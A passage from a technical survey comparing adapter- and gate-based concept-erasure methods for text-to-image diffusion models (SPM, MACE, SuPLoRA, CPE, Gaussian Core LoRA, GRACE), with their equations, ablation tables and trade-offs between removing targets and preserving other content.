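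SPM trains the adapter with ESD's loss, in which $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure, but lets the user replace the empty prompt with another anchor. This loss does not protect other content, so SPM adds one safeguard during training and another during image generation.

### Anchoring without a retain list

The training safeguard is a retain loss. For other concepts, it keeps the predictions of the model with its adapter, $\epsilon_{\theta,M}$, close to the original ones:

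$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta,M}(c) - \epsilon_\theta(c) \rVert^2, \qquad P(c) \propto \big(1 - |\cos(c, c_t)|\big)^\alpha$$

Training draws the concepts $c$ from the space of text embeddings, so nobody has to list them. The rule on the right sets how often it draws each one. With $\alpha = 1$, the published setting, training is nine times as likely to draw a concept whose similarity to the target is 0.1 as one whose similarity is 0.9.

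Lyu and colleagues chose this rule so that synonyms would disappear along with the target, but it also gives the target's close neighbors the least protection. SPEED's filter and adversarial preservation concentrate instead on the concepts that an edit damages most.

### Scaling each adapter by the prompt

While the model runs, a gate multiplies each adapter's contribution by a number $\gamma$ that depends on the prompt $p$ and the adapter's target $c$:

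$$\gamma_c(p) = \max\left(\cos(p, c),\ \frac{|T(c) \cap T(p)|}{|T(c)|}\right)$$

The cosine compares CLIP's embeddings of the whole prompt and the target's name. The fraction is the share of the name's tokens, $T(c)$, that appear in the prompt. With several adapters installed, the layer computes

$$y = Wx + \sum_c \gamma_c\,(v_{\text{reg},c}^\top x)\,v_{\text{sig},c}$$

A model with a Van Gogh adapter might receive a prompt for a swirling night sky over a village in the style of Van Gogh. The prompt's cosine similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, because most of its words describe the scene. But it contains both tokens of the name, so the fraction is 1 and the adapter works at full strength.

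A prompt for a portrait in the style of Picasso shares no tokens with "Van Gogh", so $\gamma$ is just the cosine similarity. If that is 0.3, and anchoring has reduced the adapter's response to such prompts to a tenth of its response to Van Gogh, the output moves by 3% of the full amount, because the effects of the two safeguards multiply.

SPM's gate has no threshold, so almost any prompt partly activates each adapter. AdaVD's gate, by comparison, stays nearly closed below a threshold. SPM's gate can also respond to wording regardless of meaning. A prompt for a white van contains one of the two tokens in "Van Gogh", which sets the gate to at least 0.5. If a prompt describes *The Starry Night* without naming the painter, only cosine similarity sets the gate, so SPM applies the erasure at partial strength when it should apply it fully. Concept Pinpoint Eraser, a later method, trains a gate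 inside the adapter instead of using a fixed rule.

### SPM's results with one to twenty targets

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy alone, then Snoopy and Mickey, then Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob. They generated 800 images of each concept and compared those of the retained concepts with the original model's images. On the CLIP scale used here, the unedited model scores 74.43 for Snoopy.

| Method | Snoopy's CLIP score, one target | Pikachu's FID: 1 / 2 / 3 targets | Legislators' FID: 1 / 2 / 3 targets |
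|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44.50 | 72 / 114 / 137 | 55 / 65 / 74 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 71 / 105 / 103 | 56 / 56 / 56 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 43 / 130 / 168 | 47 / 152 / 185 |
| SPM | 55.48 | 19 / 27 / 33 | 7 / 16 / 21 |

SPM did by far the least damage, and its FID on COCO captions stayed within 0.02 of the unedited model's. But its FID for legislators nearly tripled when the number of targets rose from one to three. One would expect this from gates that never fully close, since each new adapter adds a little to every image.

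Removal is harder to judge. CLIP matched 20% of SPM's images and 78% of ESD's to the anchor rather than to "Snoopy". But the anchor was the empty prompt, so CLIP may have matched any cartoon animal to "Snoopy". Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient based on sample images.

The SPM paper shows only sample images for its test of erasing 20 Disney characters. As the number of targets grew, ESD's images of other content drifted toward empty backgrounds, while SPM's kept their subjects. In *DyME*, Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) measured the effect of adding targets and found that both SPM and MACE got significantly worse, even when each image called for erasing only one concept.

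SPM also worked on styles and single paintings. After it erased Van Gogh, the FID for Picasso's style was 35, compared with 95 under ESD. The two methods removed Van Gogh about equally well. When the target was *The Starry Night* alone, Lyu and colleagues used a copy detector to score how similar each image was to the original model's version. The target scored 0.09, while *Sunflowers* and *Café Terrace at Night* scored 0.84 and 0.87. SPM protected Minnie Mouse less well, and her images deteriorated when Mickey was erased. Lyu and colleagues question whether this should count as damage, given that she has Mickey's round black ears.

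### What each safeguard contributed

An ablation with Mickey as the target separates the two parts. The unedited model's CLIP score for Mickey is 71.94.

| Version | Mickey's CLIP score | Snoopy's FID | Pikachu's FID | Dogs' FID | Legislators' FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.68 | 103.50 | 98.70 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 50.33 | 42.69 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 42.25 | 35.61 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
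| Both | 63.04 | 31.28 | 25.62 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

Either safeguard alone cuts the damage by more than half. The gate protects the other characters better, while anchoring protects dogs and legislators slightly better, which is consistent with a sampling rule that picks distant concepts more often.

Both also raise Mickey's own score, which falls only a third as far with the two together as with neither. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to changes in the background and other parts of the picture. This explanation is plausible because RECE's low score for Snoopy had a similar cause. The samples from Lyu and colleagues show no Mickey in any version, but they don't report how many images still show him.

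Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 strengthened the erasure of Snoopy, lowering its score from 55.48 to 50.59. This did little harm to images of Mickey, whose FID rose only from 28.39 to 29.80.

The results also suggest that the adapters don't work independently. Mickey's score was 63.04 with the Mickey adapter alone and 71.52 with the Snoopy adapter alone, which barely affected it. With both installed, the score was 52.04, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined. Unless the experiments used different Mickey adapters, one adapter changes the inputs that reach the other. This helped erase Mickey, but the same interaction could harm a concept that should be preserved.

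### Moving adapters to other models

Because an SPM adapter is separate from the model's weights, it also works on other models whose layers have the same shape. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used them without retraining on v1.5 and on the popular community models ChilloutMix, RealisticVision and DreamShaper. In the sample images, the erased concepts disappeared and other content stayed consistent, but they reported no scores for this test. Stable Diffusion v2.1 and SDXL have different layers, so they need their own adapters.

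Transfer was less reliable for nudity. On v1.4, the adapter reduced detected body parts by 85.3%. On a community model, the figures in one example stayed unclothed until Lyu and colleagues doubled the adapter's strength by hand. When "cat" was the erased concept, community models sometimes turned cat-like characters into people who still had cat ears.

An SPM adapter takes 1.2 hours to train on an A100, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD, so SPM is slower for a single model. But SPM adapters can be transferred between models, so erasing 20 concepts from five models took 24.5 hours in total, compared with 70.25 for ESD. Each installed adapter adds 0.15 seconds to the time it takes to generate an image, which is otherwise 3 seconds. Twenty adapters double that time, and a hundred would raise it to 18 seconds.

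### MACE: removing traces from the surrounding words

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also trains one adapter per target, but it produces a single set of edited weights. It starts with a problem that SPM doesn't address directly, which is that CLIP's text encoder mixes information between words. In "puppy on the grass", the words after "puppy" and the end-of-prompt marker carry some of the meaning of "puppy". When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding for "puppy" with the one for the end marker, the model still drew a puppy.

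MACE therefore edits the words around the target before it touches the target itself. For each cross-attention matrix $W$, it finds the $W'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert W' e_i^f - W e_i^g \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W' e_j^p - W e_j^p \rVert^2$$

In the first sum, $e_i^f$ is the embedding of a surrounding word, such as "photo" in "airplane in a photo", and $e_i^g$ is the embedding of the same word in "sky in a photo". This sum leaves out the word "airplane" because changing it here could harm other concepts that share the word. The second sum protects other embeddings $e_j^p$, which come from COCO captions by default. The objective has the same form as UCE's, so it has the same kind of exact solution.

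### One LoRA per target, trained on masked attention

The original model then draws eight pictures of each target, and Grounded-SAM, a tool that outlines the object a word refers to, produces a mask $M$ of where the target appears. Training adds noise to these pictures, passes them through the model and minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_l \lVert A^i_{t,l} \odot M \rVert_F^2$$

where $A^i_{t,l}$ is the attention map of token $i$ at layer $l$ and time step $t$, and $S$ contains the tokens of the target's name. The product with $M$ keeps only the attention inside the outline. As the loss falls, the part of the image where Bill Clinton would appear takes less and less from the words "Bill Clinton". Only the LoRA matrices change, for 50 steps per target.

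This loss has no preservation term. MACE instead protects other people called Bill through its choice of time steps. Early in generation, when the image is mostly noise, the model produces something general like a face, and the particular identity emerges later. MACE therefore trains mostly on steps 200 to 400 of 1,000, where less noise remains, so that images of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray diverge before the edit has much effect.

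MACE's ablations complicate SPEED's finding that it is better to leave the key matrices unchanged. Training only the value matrices left 38.65% of retained celebrities recognizable, compared with 80.54% for training only the keys. MACE's loss is computed from attention maps, which depend directly on the keys. The values can lower it only through their effect on later layers, so they probably have to change more.

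### What merging gives up

To combine the adapters, one could add them up with weights that sum to one. MACE instead looks for a single matrix $W^*$ that reproduces each adapter's output on that adapter's own target:

$$\sum_i \sum_j \lVert W^* e_{ij}^f - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}^f \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \lVert W^* e_j^p - W e_j^p \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for target $i$, and $e_{ij}^f$ are embeddings from prompts for that target. The preservation term pulls the outputs for protected embeddings back to those of the original $W$, which also undoes harm from the earlier edit.

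Merging is practical because it doesn't slow generation and leaves no adapter to detach. But Clinton's adapter stays active in a merged model even when the prompt is about somebody else. As under UCE, the correction for Clinton applies to every embedding that resembles his, and concepts outside the preservation term can shift as a result. To restore one target, the developer must have kept the separate adapters and must solve for $W^*$ again.

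*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, which proposes a rival method, provides the clearest evidence of this loss. After MACE erased ten objects, a classifier recognized 92.87% of the objects that should have survived. When MACE erased ten celebrities as well, the figure fell to 81.25%. With 20 objects and 20 celebrities erased, it was 59.12%, compared with 79.87% for the 20 objects alone. Erasing celebrities had therefore damaged the model's ability to draw objects. Adapters that stay inactive on object prompts would not cause this damage.

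### MACE's results on 100 celebrities

Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Giphy's detector recognized in more than 99% of the original model's portraits. They erased half of them and retained the rest, and used an ablation to test the effect of each step.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Retained celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Traces removed, no adapters | 67.79% | 85.05% |
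| Adapters added up | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| Adapters fused by formula | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full MACE, with selected time steps | 4.31% | 84.56% |

Adding up the adapters erased almost all the celebrities, including most of those who should have been kept. With equal weights, each of the 100 adapters would count for only 1%, so such a strong effect suggests that they all change the model in much the same way and together suppress celebrities in general. Fusing the adapters by formula nearly doubled the share of retained celebrities recognized. Choosing the time steps raised that share by another 23 points and also improved removal. That gain is probably larger here than elsewhere, because many of the celebrities share first names.

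The 100 retained celebrities are also in MACE's preservation terms, so 84.56% measures how well it protects people on its preservation list. SPEED later did slightly better in the same kind of test. MACE has done much worse at protecting concepts close to the erased one, as in the earlier Snoopy tests.

In tests that erased ten everyday classes one at a time, CLIP still recognized the erased class in 8.49% of images under MACE and 13.54% under UCE. When prompts used synonyms, such as "aircraft" for "airplane", the rates were 10.53% under MACE and 23.18% under UCE. MACE removed the target more thoroughly, but its accuracy on the other nine classes was about a point lower, at 97.35% compared with 98.45% for UCE.

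Erasing 100 artists with MACE lowered their average CLIP score from 29.63 to 22.59, while the score for 100 retained artists fell only from 28.90 to 28.58. UCE lowered the erased artists' score slightly further, to 21.31, but reduced the retained artists' score to 25.70. MACE also lowered the score for everyday captions from 31.34 to 29.51. Lu and colleagues note that the balance between removal and preservation worsens as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 100, which could be a problem for anyone who wants to erase thousands.

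### SuPLoRA: one adapter for a group of targets

SuPLoRA, the method in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, is meant to protect the parent category that similar targets share, such as "bird" for "jay", "macaw" and "bald eagle". It groups the targets, uses a language model to name each group's parent, and trains one adapter for each group.

The adapter is a LoRA, so a layer with input $h$ computes $Wh + ABh$. SuPLoRA fixes $B$ before training, with rows orthogonal to the main directions of the parent's embeddings, and trains only $A$. An input along those directions gives $Bh = 0$, so the adapter doesn't change the layer's output for that input, whatever the value of $A$. SPEED imposes the same kind of condition on a weight change.

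In two dimensions, let "person" be $(1, 0)$ and Adam Driver be $(0.8, 0.6)$, with $B = (0, 1)$ orthogonal to "person". Then $Bh$ is 0 for "person" and 0.6 for Driver, so the adapter can act only on what distinguishes him from people in general. But $Bh$ is −0.6 for a retained celebrity at $(0.8, -0.6)$, so protecting the parent concept "person" does not protect the other people it covers.

For those, SuPLoRA relies on two other terms, MACE's attention loss and the ordinary diffusion loss on the area outside the mask, which is added so that the model still draws the rest of the picture normally. It then merges the adapters with MACE's fusion formula, which is a least-squares fit, so the parent's protection is no longer exact after the merge.

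The main test erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for nudity at once. Before erasure, classifiers recognized about 97% of the objects and 87% of the celebrities. The last column shows the CLIP score for parent categories.

| Method | Erased recognized: celebrities / objects | Retained recognized: celebrities / objects | Parents' CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 10.0% / 65.0% | 78.5% / 63.5% | 26.00 |
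| MACE | 6.3% / 9.2% | 78.5% / 50.6% | 25.51 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% / 4.2% | 83.4% / 65.0% | 26.09 |

SuPLoRA best balances erasure and preservation, though it still lost about a third of the objects it was meant to keep. SPM preserved nearly as many, but mainly because it erased so few of its targets. The comparison may have been unfair to SPM, since it lists 20 minutes of training for the method, while Lyu and colleagues needed 72 minutes for a single concept.

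In the ablations, most of the benefit for the parent came from freezing $B$, which limits what the adapter can learn, rather than from the particular values chosen for it. Training both $A$ and $B$ gave a CLIP score of 25.19 for the parents. Freezing $B$ at random values raised the score to 26.08, and setting it at right angles to the parent raised it only to 26.21. Setting $B$ at right angles did help the other members, and raised recognition of retained objects from 59.87% to 61.50% and of retained celebrities from 81.12% to 83.38%.

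Grouping mostly saved space. It reduced the adapters' size from 28.5 to 7.11 megabytes and changed accuracy on retained concepts by less than half a point. It also requires related targets, and several of the 30 objects, including the dalmatian and the fireboat, were alone in their groups.

### Keeping many adapters separate

DyME, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a LoRA for each concept and activates only those needed for a particular image instead of merging them all. Adding more LoRAs therefore doesn't by itself do more damage. A person or program still has to choose which LoRAs to activate for each prompt, a choice that SPM's gate makes in that method.

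When several adapters are active together, they can interfere. Liu and colleagues compared the changes that pairs of adapters make to cross-attention outputs and found that adapters for similar concepts change them in similar directions. DyME's training therefore penalizes the cosine similarity between these changes. It adds a condition on the weights that is meant to keep the changes at right angles for every prompt:

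$$M_i^\top M_j + M_j^\top M_i = 0$$

where $M_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes to the product of the value and output matrices. The proof has a gap, because the condition guarantees right angles only when both adapters work with the same attention pattern. The stronger condition $M_i^\top M_j = 0$ would cover every case. By their measure, which combines removal and preservation, DyME stayed above 90% as the collection grew.

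*GRACE*, by Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind RECE), adjusts the weights of active adapters according to how much their directions overlap. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) points to a different limit, which is that most adapter methods apply the same learned update to every prompt for a target. A broad concept like nudity takes many forms, and a single update may average what each form requires.

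Separate adapters, like AdaVD's subtraction, are also easy to remove, because someone can load the weights without them. A developer could prevent this by adding $v_{\text{sig}}v_{\text{reg}}^\top$ to each weight matrix before releasing the model. But SPM's gate, like AdaVD's, can't be merged into the weights, so the merged model is in effect the version with anchoring only, which did clearly more damage in the Mickey ablation. With many targets, adding up the adapters could also do the kind of damage it did in MACE's ablation.

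## Concept Pinpoint Eraser: adapters that learn when to act

Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) trains its gate together with the adapter, so the gate can learn to separate prompts that SPM's fixed similarity rule would confuse, such as those for Bill Clinton and Bill Murray. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) motivate the method in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* with a mathematical argument that edits without a gate may be unable to protect a wide range of other concepts.

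### The argument against linear edits

Changing a key or value matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ changes the output for an embedding $e$ from $We$ to $We + \Delta W e$. The edit adds a linear function of the embedding, whether $\Delta W$ comes from a formula, fine-tuning or a merged LoRA. UCE, SPEED and MACE all work this way.

Lee and colleagues first limit how far such an edit can move a cross-attention layer's output for a prompt with token embeddings $E$:

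$$\text{change in output} \le \sum_h \big[C_1^h\,\lVert \Delta W_K^h E \rVert_F + C_2^h\,\lVert \Delta W_V^h E \rVert_F\big]$$

Here $h$ indexes the layer's attention heads, and the constants depend on the original weights and on assumed bounds on the size of the embeddings and queries. Erasing a target requires $\Delta W E$ to be large for that target, while keeping it small for another concept guarantees that the other concept changes little.

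Their main theorem gives the average size of $\Delta W e$ for retained concepts. It assumes that the retained embeddings form clusters. A share $\pi_r$ of them belongs to cluster $r$, which has center $\mu_r$ and scatters around it as a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For a single token,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W e \rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2\Big)\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 + \sum_r \pi_r \lVert \Delta W \mu_r \rVert^2$$

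The sum over centers is zero if the edit leaves every center unchanged. The scatter term is zero only if there is no edit, and it grows with the size of the edit.

Under these assumptions, any linear edit that erases something must change some retained embeddings, though possibly too little to notice. Suppose the target's embedding has length one, the smallest possible $\Delta W$ changes its output by one unit, and retained embeddings typically lie 0.5 from their cluster's center. Spread over 768 dimensions, that distance is $0.5/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.018$ in any one direction, so the scatter term moves a retained embedding about 1.8% as far as the target. If the edit must also leave unchanged a center with a similarity of 0.9 to the target, the figure rises to 4.1%. Without that constraint but with 100 mutually orthogonal targets, it is 18%, which could do visible damage.

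The assumption of equal scatter also excludes the case that null-space methods rely on. For a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the scatter term becomes $\text{Tr}(\Delta W \Sigma \Delta W^\top)$, which is zero if the edit uses only directions in which the retained embeddings don't vary. SPEED looks for such directions, but they run out as the retained concepts become more diverse, the situation that concerns Lee and colleagues.

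A large $\Delta W E$ doesn't necessarily change the picture either, because the first result is only an upper limit. For example, an edit that shifts every token's key by the same vector leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Lee and colleagues then show that the damage would be zero if a function multiplied the edit by 1 for target embeddings and by 0 for all others. They concede that finding such a function is infeasible. Under their assumptions it can't exist, because a Gaussian cluster has nonzero density everywhere, including where the target lies. The argument therefore supports using a gate, but only an imperfect one is possible.

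### How CPE's gate works

CPE adds a module called a residual attention gate to the output of each key and value matrix. With one column of $E$ per token and $m$ tokens, the module for one target computes

$$R(E) = \Delta W\, E\, A\, S, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(U_1E)^\top (U_2E)}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad S = \text{diag}\big(\text{sigmoid}(v^\top E A)\big)$$

The matrix $A$ mixes each token with the others, so the result for "Bill" can depend on whether "Clinton" or "Murray" follows. The vector $v$ scores each mixed token, and the sigmoid turns that score into a gate value between 0 and 1. The update $\Delta W$ is a LoRA, of rank one for celebrities and artists. All cross-attention layers share $U_1$, $U_2$ and $v$, but each key or value matrix has its own $\Delta W$. The adapter for one celebrity or artist adds less than 0.01% to the model's parameters.

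When adapters for several targets are installed, CPE compares their gate values at each token and applies only the adapter with the highest value. This avoids the small leftover effects that add up under SPM. As with SPM, a developer can't fold the gate into the model's weights, and anyone who has the files can leave the adapters out.

### Training the gate to stay closed, and to open

The erasing loss moves the target's keys and values to those of an anchor, such as "a person" for a celebrity, and slightly beyond:

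$$\big\lVert W E_t + R(E_t) - \big[W E_a - \eta\, W(E_t - E_a)\big] \big\rVert^2$$

The attention anchoring loss, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert R(E_r) \rVert_F$, trains the module to output zero for retained concepts. Despite its name, it does not involve the anchor that replaces the target.

For each celebrity, the retain set consists of the 50 most similar names from a pool of 500 that ChatGPT suggested, plus 100 phrases close in meaning to "celebrities". Training also adds noise to their embeddings and blends pairs of them, so that the gate learns to stay closed around and between the listed concepts. Hugh Jackman's list includes eight people whom the same experiment also erased, among them Chris Evans. This would be a contradiction in a joint edit like SPEED's, but here each celebrity has a separate module, so Jackman's can leave Evans unchanged while Evans's own module erases him.

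A gate trained on a few prompts for the target may stay closed when the wording changes, so CPE alternates between attack and defense. It first freezes the module and trains 16 vectors that restore the original model's keys and values when added to the target's embeddings. It then retrains the module to erase the target with those vectors added. CPE uses five stages of training for celebrities, ten for artists and twenty for explicit content. This adversarial training increases the time per celebrity from about two minutes to seven. RECE finds such embeddings with a formula, which is much faster.

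### CPE's results

Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities and checked the effect on 100 other celebrities, 100 artists, and 64 words meant to name fictional characters. They collected these words partly by automatic word similarity, and some, such as "lowkey" and "superbe", do not name characters.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized | Artists' CLIP score | Characters' CLIP score |
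|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.35% | 90.86% | 28.96 | 29.14 |
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 26.65 | 25.82 |
| UCE | 0.09% | 34.42% | 20.41 | 19.53 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 27.25 | 27.47 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 29.01 | 29.27 |

CPE comes close to UCE on removal and does the least damage. The figure for other celebrities partly covers people it had protected, since Jackman's retain set alone includes eight of the 100, such as Keanu Reeves. The artists and characters are a better test of content outside the retain set, and their scores didn't fall.

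The difference was much larger when Lee and colleagues erased 100 artists. Afterward, the detector recognized celebrities in 89.80% of images under CPE, 10.79% under MACE and 3.71% under UCE. Artists and celebrities are both known by personal names, and neither MACE's nor CPE's retain set for this test included celebrities. MACE's contained artists and COCO captions, and CPE's contained artists and phrases like "famous artists". CPE's gate therefore seems to have stayed closed for celebrities without being trained on them. CPE also removed the artists' styles slightly better than MACE or UCE, with a CLIP score of 20.67.

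In the test on explicit content, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 111 after MACE, 89 after RECE and 40 after CPE. CPE had erased four words and RECE only "nudity"; when CPE erased only that word, 65 remained. Erasing all four words with CPE lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions only from 31.34 to 31.19. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack still recovered nudity from CPE in 30.28% of cases, less than half the rate for RECE but more than the 21.13% for AdvUnlearn.

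The ablation on 50 celebrities shows what each part does.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized | Artists' CLIP score | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 29.01 | 31.29 |
| No gate | 9.83% | 83.96% | 25.64 | 29.56 |
| No anchoring loss | 0.07% | 72.54% | 28.12 | 30.83 |
| No adversarial training | 2.23% | 88.31% | 29.02 | 31.27 |

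Removing the gate did the most harm to artists and everyday captions, which are far from the targets. Removing the anchoring loss did the most harm to other celebrities. The erasing loss can apparently train a gate to distinguish Hugh Jackman from a landscape painter, but training it to distinguish him from other actors requires examples of them.

Without the gate, CPE makes the kind of linear edit that the theorem is about. This version still kept 83.96% of other celebrities recognizable, so linearity weakens protection here but doesn't prevent it. Part of the loss may come from how the modules combine, because CPE can't select one module per token without gate values.

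### Gaussian Core LoRA: a gate fitted to the target's prompts

CPE learns its gate by gradient descent, while *Gaussian Core LoRA* calculates one from statistics of prompts for the target concept before training the adapter. Gaussian Core LoRA is meant for broad concepts such as violence, for which it assembles 1,000 prompts from templates.

It averages the token embeddings of each prompt and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the directions that account for 95% of the variation among these averages. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians, with three to five components for the unsafe concepts tested. For a new prompt with features $z$, the squared distance to component $k$, measured relative to that component's spread, is

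$$d_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

Each component gets a radius $\tau_k$ large enough to cover a chosen percentage $\beta$ of its training prompts, either 90% or 95%. The gate is

$$g(z) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1 - r(z)}{0.2}\right), \qquad r(z) = \min_k \frac{d_k(z)}{\tau_k}$$

At the boundary, $r = 1$ and the gate is half open. The gate is 92% open at $r = 0.5$, 8% open at $r = 1.5$, and less than 1% open at $r = 2$. It multiplies a LoRA whose update also depends on which component the prompt belongs to.

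The gate's statistics come only from target prompts, which could make it respond to the wrong features. If every training prompt were equally violent, PCA would discard the direction that represents violence because it would not vary among them. The gate would then respond to the subjects and scenes of the training prompts, with or without violence. Real prompts express violence in varying ways, so some of that direction probably survives. The gate also averages over tokens, so a brief violent phrase in a long, otherwise harmless prompt has little effect on $z$.

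Across seven categories of unsafe prompt, a classifier flagged 4.6% of images on average, compared with 6.1% for MACE and 33.1% for the unedited model. FID on COCO captions was 22.6, against 38.5 for MACE. These figures don't show how much the gate contributed, because *Gaussian Core LoRA* doesn't report results for a version with only the gate removed. Its ablation compares the full method with an ordinary LoRA. Violent prompts produced flagged images 5.5% of the time with the full method and 15.3% with the ordinary LoRA, but the ablation doesn't include preservation scores.

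### GRACE: a gate that reads the image features

Unlike Gaussian Core LoRA, which has the same lead author, GRACE, by Gong and colleagues, computes the gate from the denoising network's features while the image forms. It first runs 500 target prompts through the original model and, for each selected layer, finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the features. It gives more weight to prompts that are closer to the target's name, as measured by CLIP. For the singer Ariana Grande, this gave 6 to 12 directions per layer, out of 640 or 1,280.

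During generation, GRACE averages the layer's features over the image to get a vector $\bar h$ and measures the share of its length that lies in the target's directions, stacked in $V$:

$$E = \frac{\lVert V^\top \bar h \rVert}{\lVert \bar h \rVert}, \qquad \gamma = \text{sigmoid}\big(40\,(E - \tau)\big), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{K/C} + 0.03$$

Here $K$ is the number of target directions and $C$ is the number of channels. The square root, $\sqrt{K/C}$, is the typical value of $E$ for a vector pointing in a random direction. With 8 directions and 1,280 channels, it is 0.079, so the threshold $\tau$ is 0.109. The gate is 97% open at $E = 0.2$. A second factor keeps the adapter weak until a chosen denoising step, because acting earlier disturbs neighboring concepts more, although it also removes more of the target.

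The margin of 0.03 is small for such a gradual sigmoid. A feature vector at the random level gives $\text{sigmoid}(-1.2) \approx 0.23$, so the gate lets through almost a quarter of the adapter's output for content unrelated to the target. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that real features aren't random and that the threshold doesn't guarantee anything about harmless prompts. They also note that using few directions doesn't show that they are specific to the target.

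Removing the gate from the version that erases nudity lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 25.38 to 22.15 and raised FID from 19.27 to 27.50. The unedited model's CLIP score was 26.73, so the gate prevented about 70% of the drop. The nudity rate was 0% with and without the gate, so the gate did not measurably weaken removal on these prompts. Keeping the gate but dropping a penalty on feature changes outside the target's directions did slightly more damage (CLIP score 21.30, FID 28.30), so what the adapter does when the gate is open matters at least as much as the gate.

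GRACE's lead over SPEED was small when only Snoopy was erased. Pikachu's FID was 19.74 under GRACE and 21.43 under SPEED, and Snoopy's CLIP score was 20.07 under GRACE and 20.90 under SPEED. With Winnie the Pooh and Hello Kitty also erased, Pikachu's FID was 23.68 under GRACE, 29.67 under SPEED and 44.32 under SPM. An attack that searches for adversarial embeddings still recovered nudity from GRACE in 41.5% of cases.

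### The two errors a gate can make

*Gaussian Core LoRA* separates a gated edit's total error into a part due to the gate and a part due to the update. Let $Y$ be 1 if a prompt calls for the target and 0 if it doesn't, let $C$ be the update the adapter makes, and let $C^*$ be the ideal one. Then

$$gC - YC^* = (g - Y)\,C^* + g\,(C - C^*)$$

The first part is the gate's error. Suppose the target is "horse". For a donkey prompt, $Y = 0$, and opening the gate at all applies some of the erasure to the donkey. For a prompt that implies a horse without naming it, $Y = 1$, and a closed gate leaves the horse unerased.

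Suppose a gate opens fully whenever a prompt's similarity to "horse" exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, the similarity is 0.95 for "a horse in a field", 0.80 for "a stallion", 0.75 for "a donkey", 0.65 for "a zebra" and 0.55 for "a jockey at the racetrack".

| Threshold | Horses let through | Neighbors damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | stallion, jockey's horse | none |
| 0.78 | jockey's horse | none |
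| 0.70 | jockey's horse | donkey |
| 0.50 | none | donkey, zebra |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.78 erases more of the target concept without damaging other concepts. Lowering it further to erase the jockey's horse also damages the donkey and the zebra, because both score higher than the jockey.

CPE has no threshold to set, but its training settings have a similar effect. Adding more noise to the retained embeddings widens the region in which the gate must stay closed, until that region reaches the targets:

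| Noise scale | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (default) | 0.37% | 88.26% |
| 0.01 | 23.56% | 89.53% |
| 0.1 | 50.39% | 90.42% |

The first increase in noise protects about one more celebrity in a hundred but makes almost a quarter of the erased ones reappear. In Gaussian Core LoRA, the radius plays the role of the threshold. Raising $\beta$ from 90% to 95% for violence lowered the share of flagged images from 6.8% to 5.5% but raised COCO FID from 21.7 to 23.2. Raising it to 100% removed no more violence but cut the COCO CLIP score from 27.1 to 25.3.

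### Improving the score instead of moving the threshold

A better gate would rank the jockey's horse above the donkey. Adversarial training moves CPE in this direction. On nudity, it lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 82.39% to 30.28% with the gate, but only from 79.58% to 52.82% without it. In the celebrity ablation, adversarial training improved removal and barely degraded images of the people the model should still generate.

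Basing the gate on image features instead of text may also help. *DSS* (2026), which presents another steering method, gives examples where gates based on text embeddings open on a sensitive word even though the image doesn't show the target. Cross-attention features from the middle of the network matched the image better.

Paraphrases can cause the opposite failure, in which the gate stays closed when it should open. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering newer transformer-based generators, scored images against the name "Snoopy". Prompts that used the name scored 28.01, and "Charlie Brown's dog" scored 24.55, not far below. The phrase shares no word with "Snoopy", so a gate that looks for the name would miss it. Yet a steering direction computed from the name alone lowered the phrase's score to 17.01. An edit learned from a name can evidently work on a paraphrase if the gate opens.

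Image features can't separate every concept from its neighbors, though. Wang and colleagues found that CPE also faces a tradeoff between removing a concept and preserving its neighbors. They estimate that 81% of the activation samples for "horse" lie close to those of a neighbor, and the figure is 78% when "mare" is the only neighbor compared. Since a mare is a horse, a gate that opens on "mare" is arguably correct, but that depends on whether the developer counts mares as part of the concept.

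## Receler, GLoCE and NLCE: limiting erasure to part of the image

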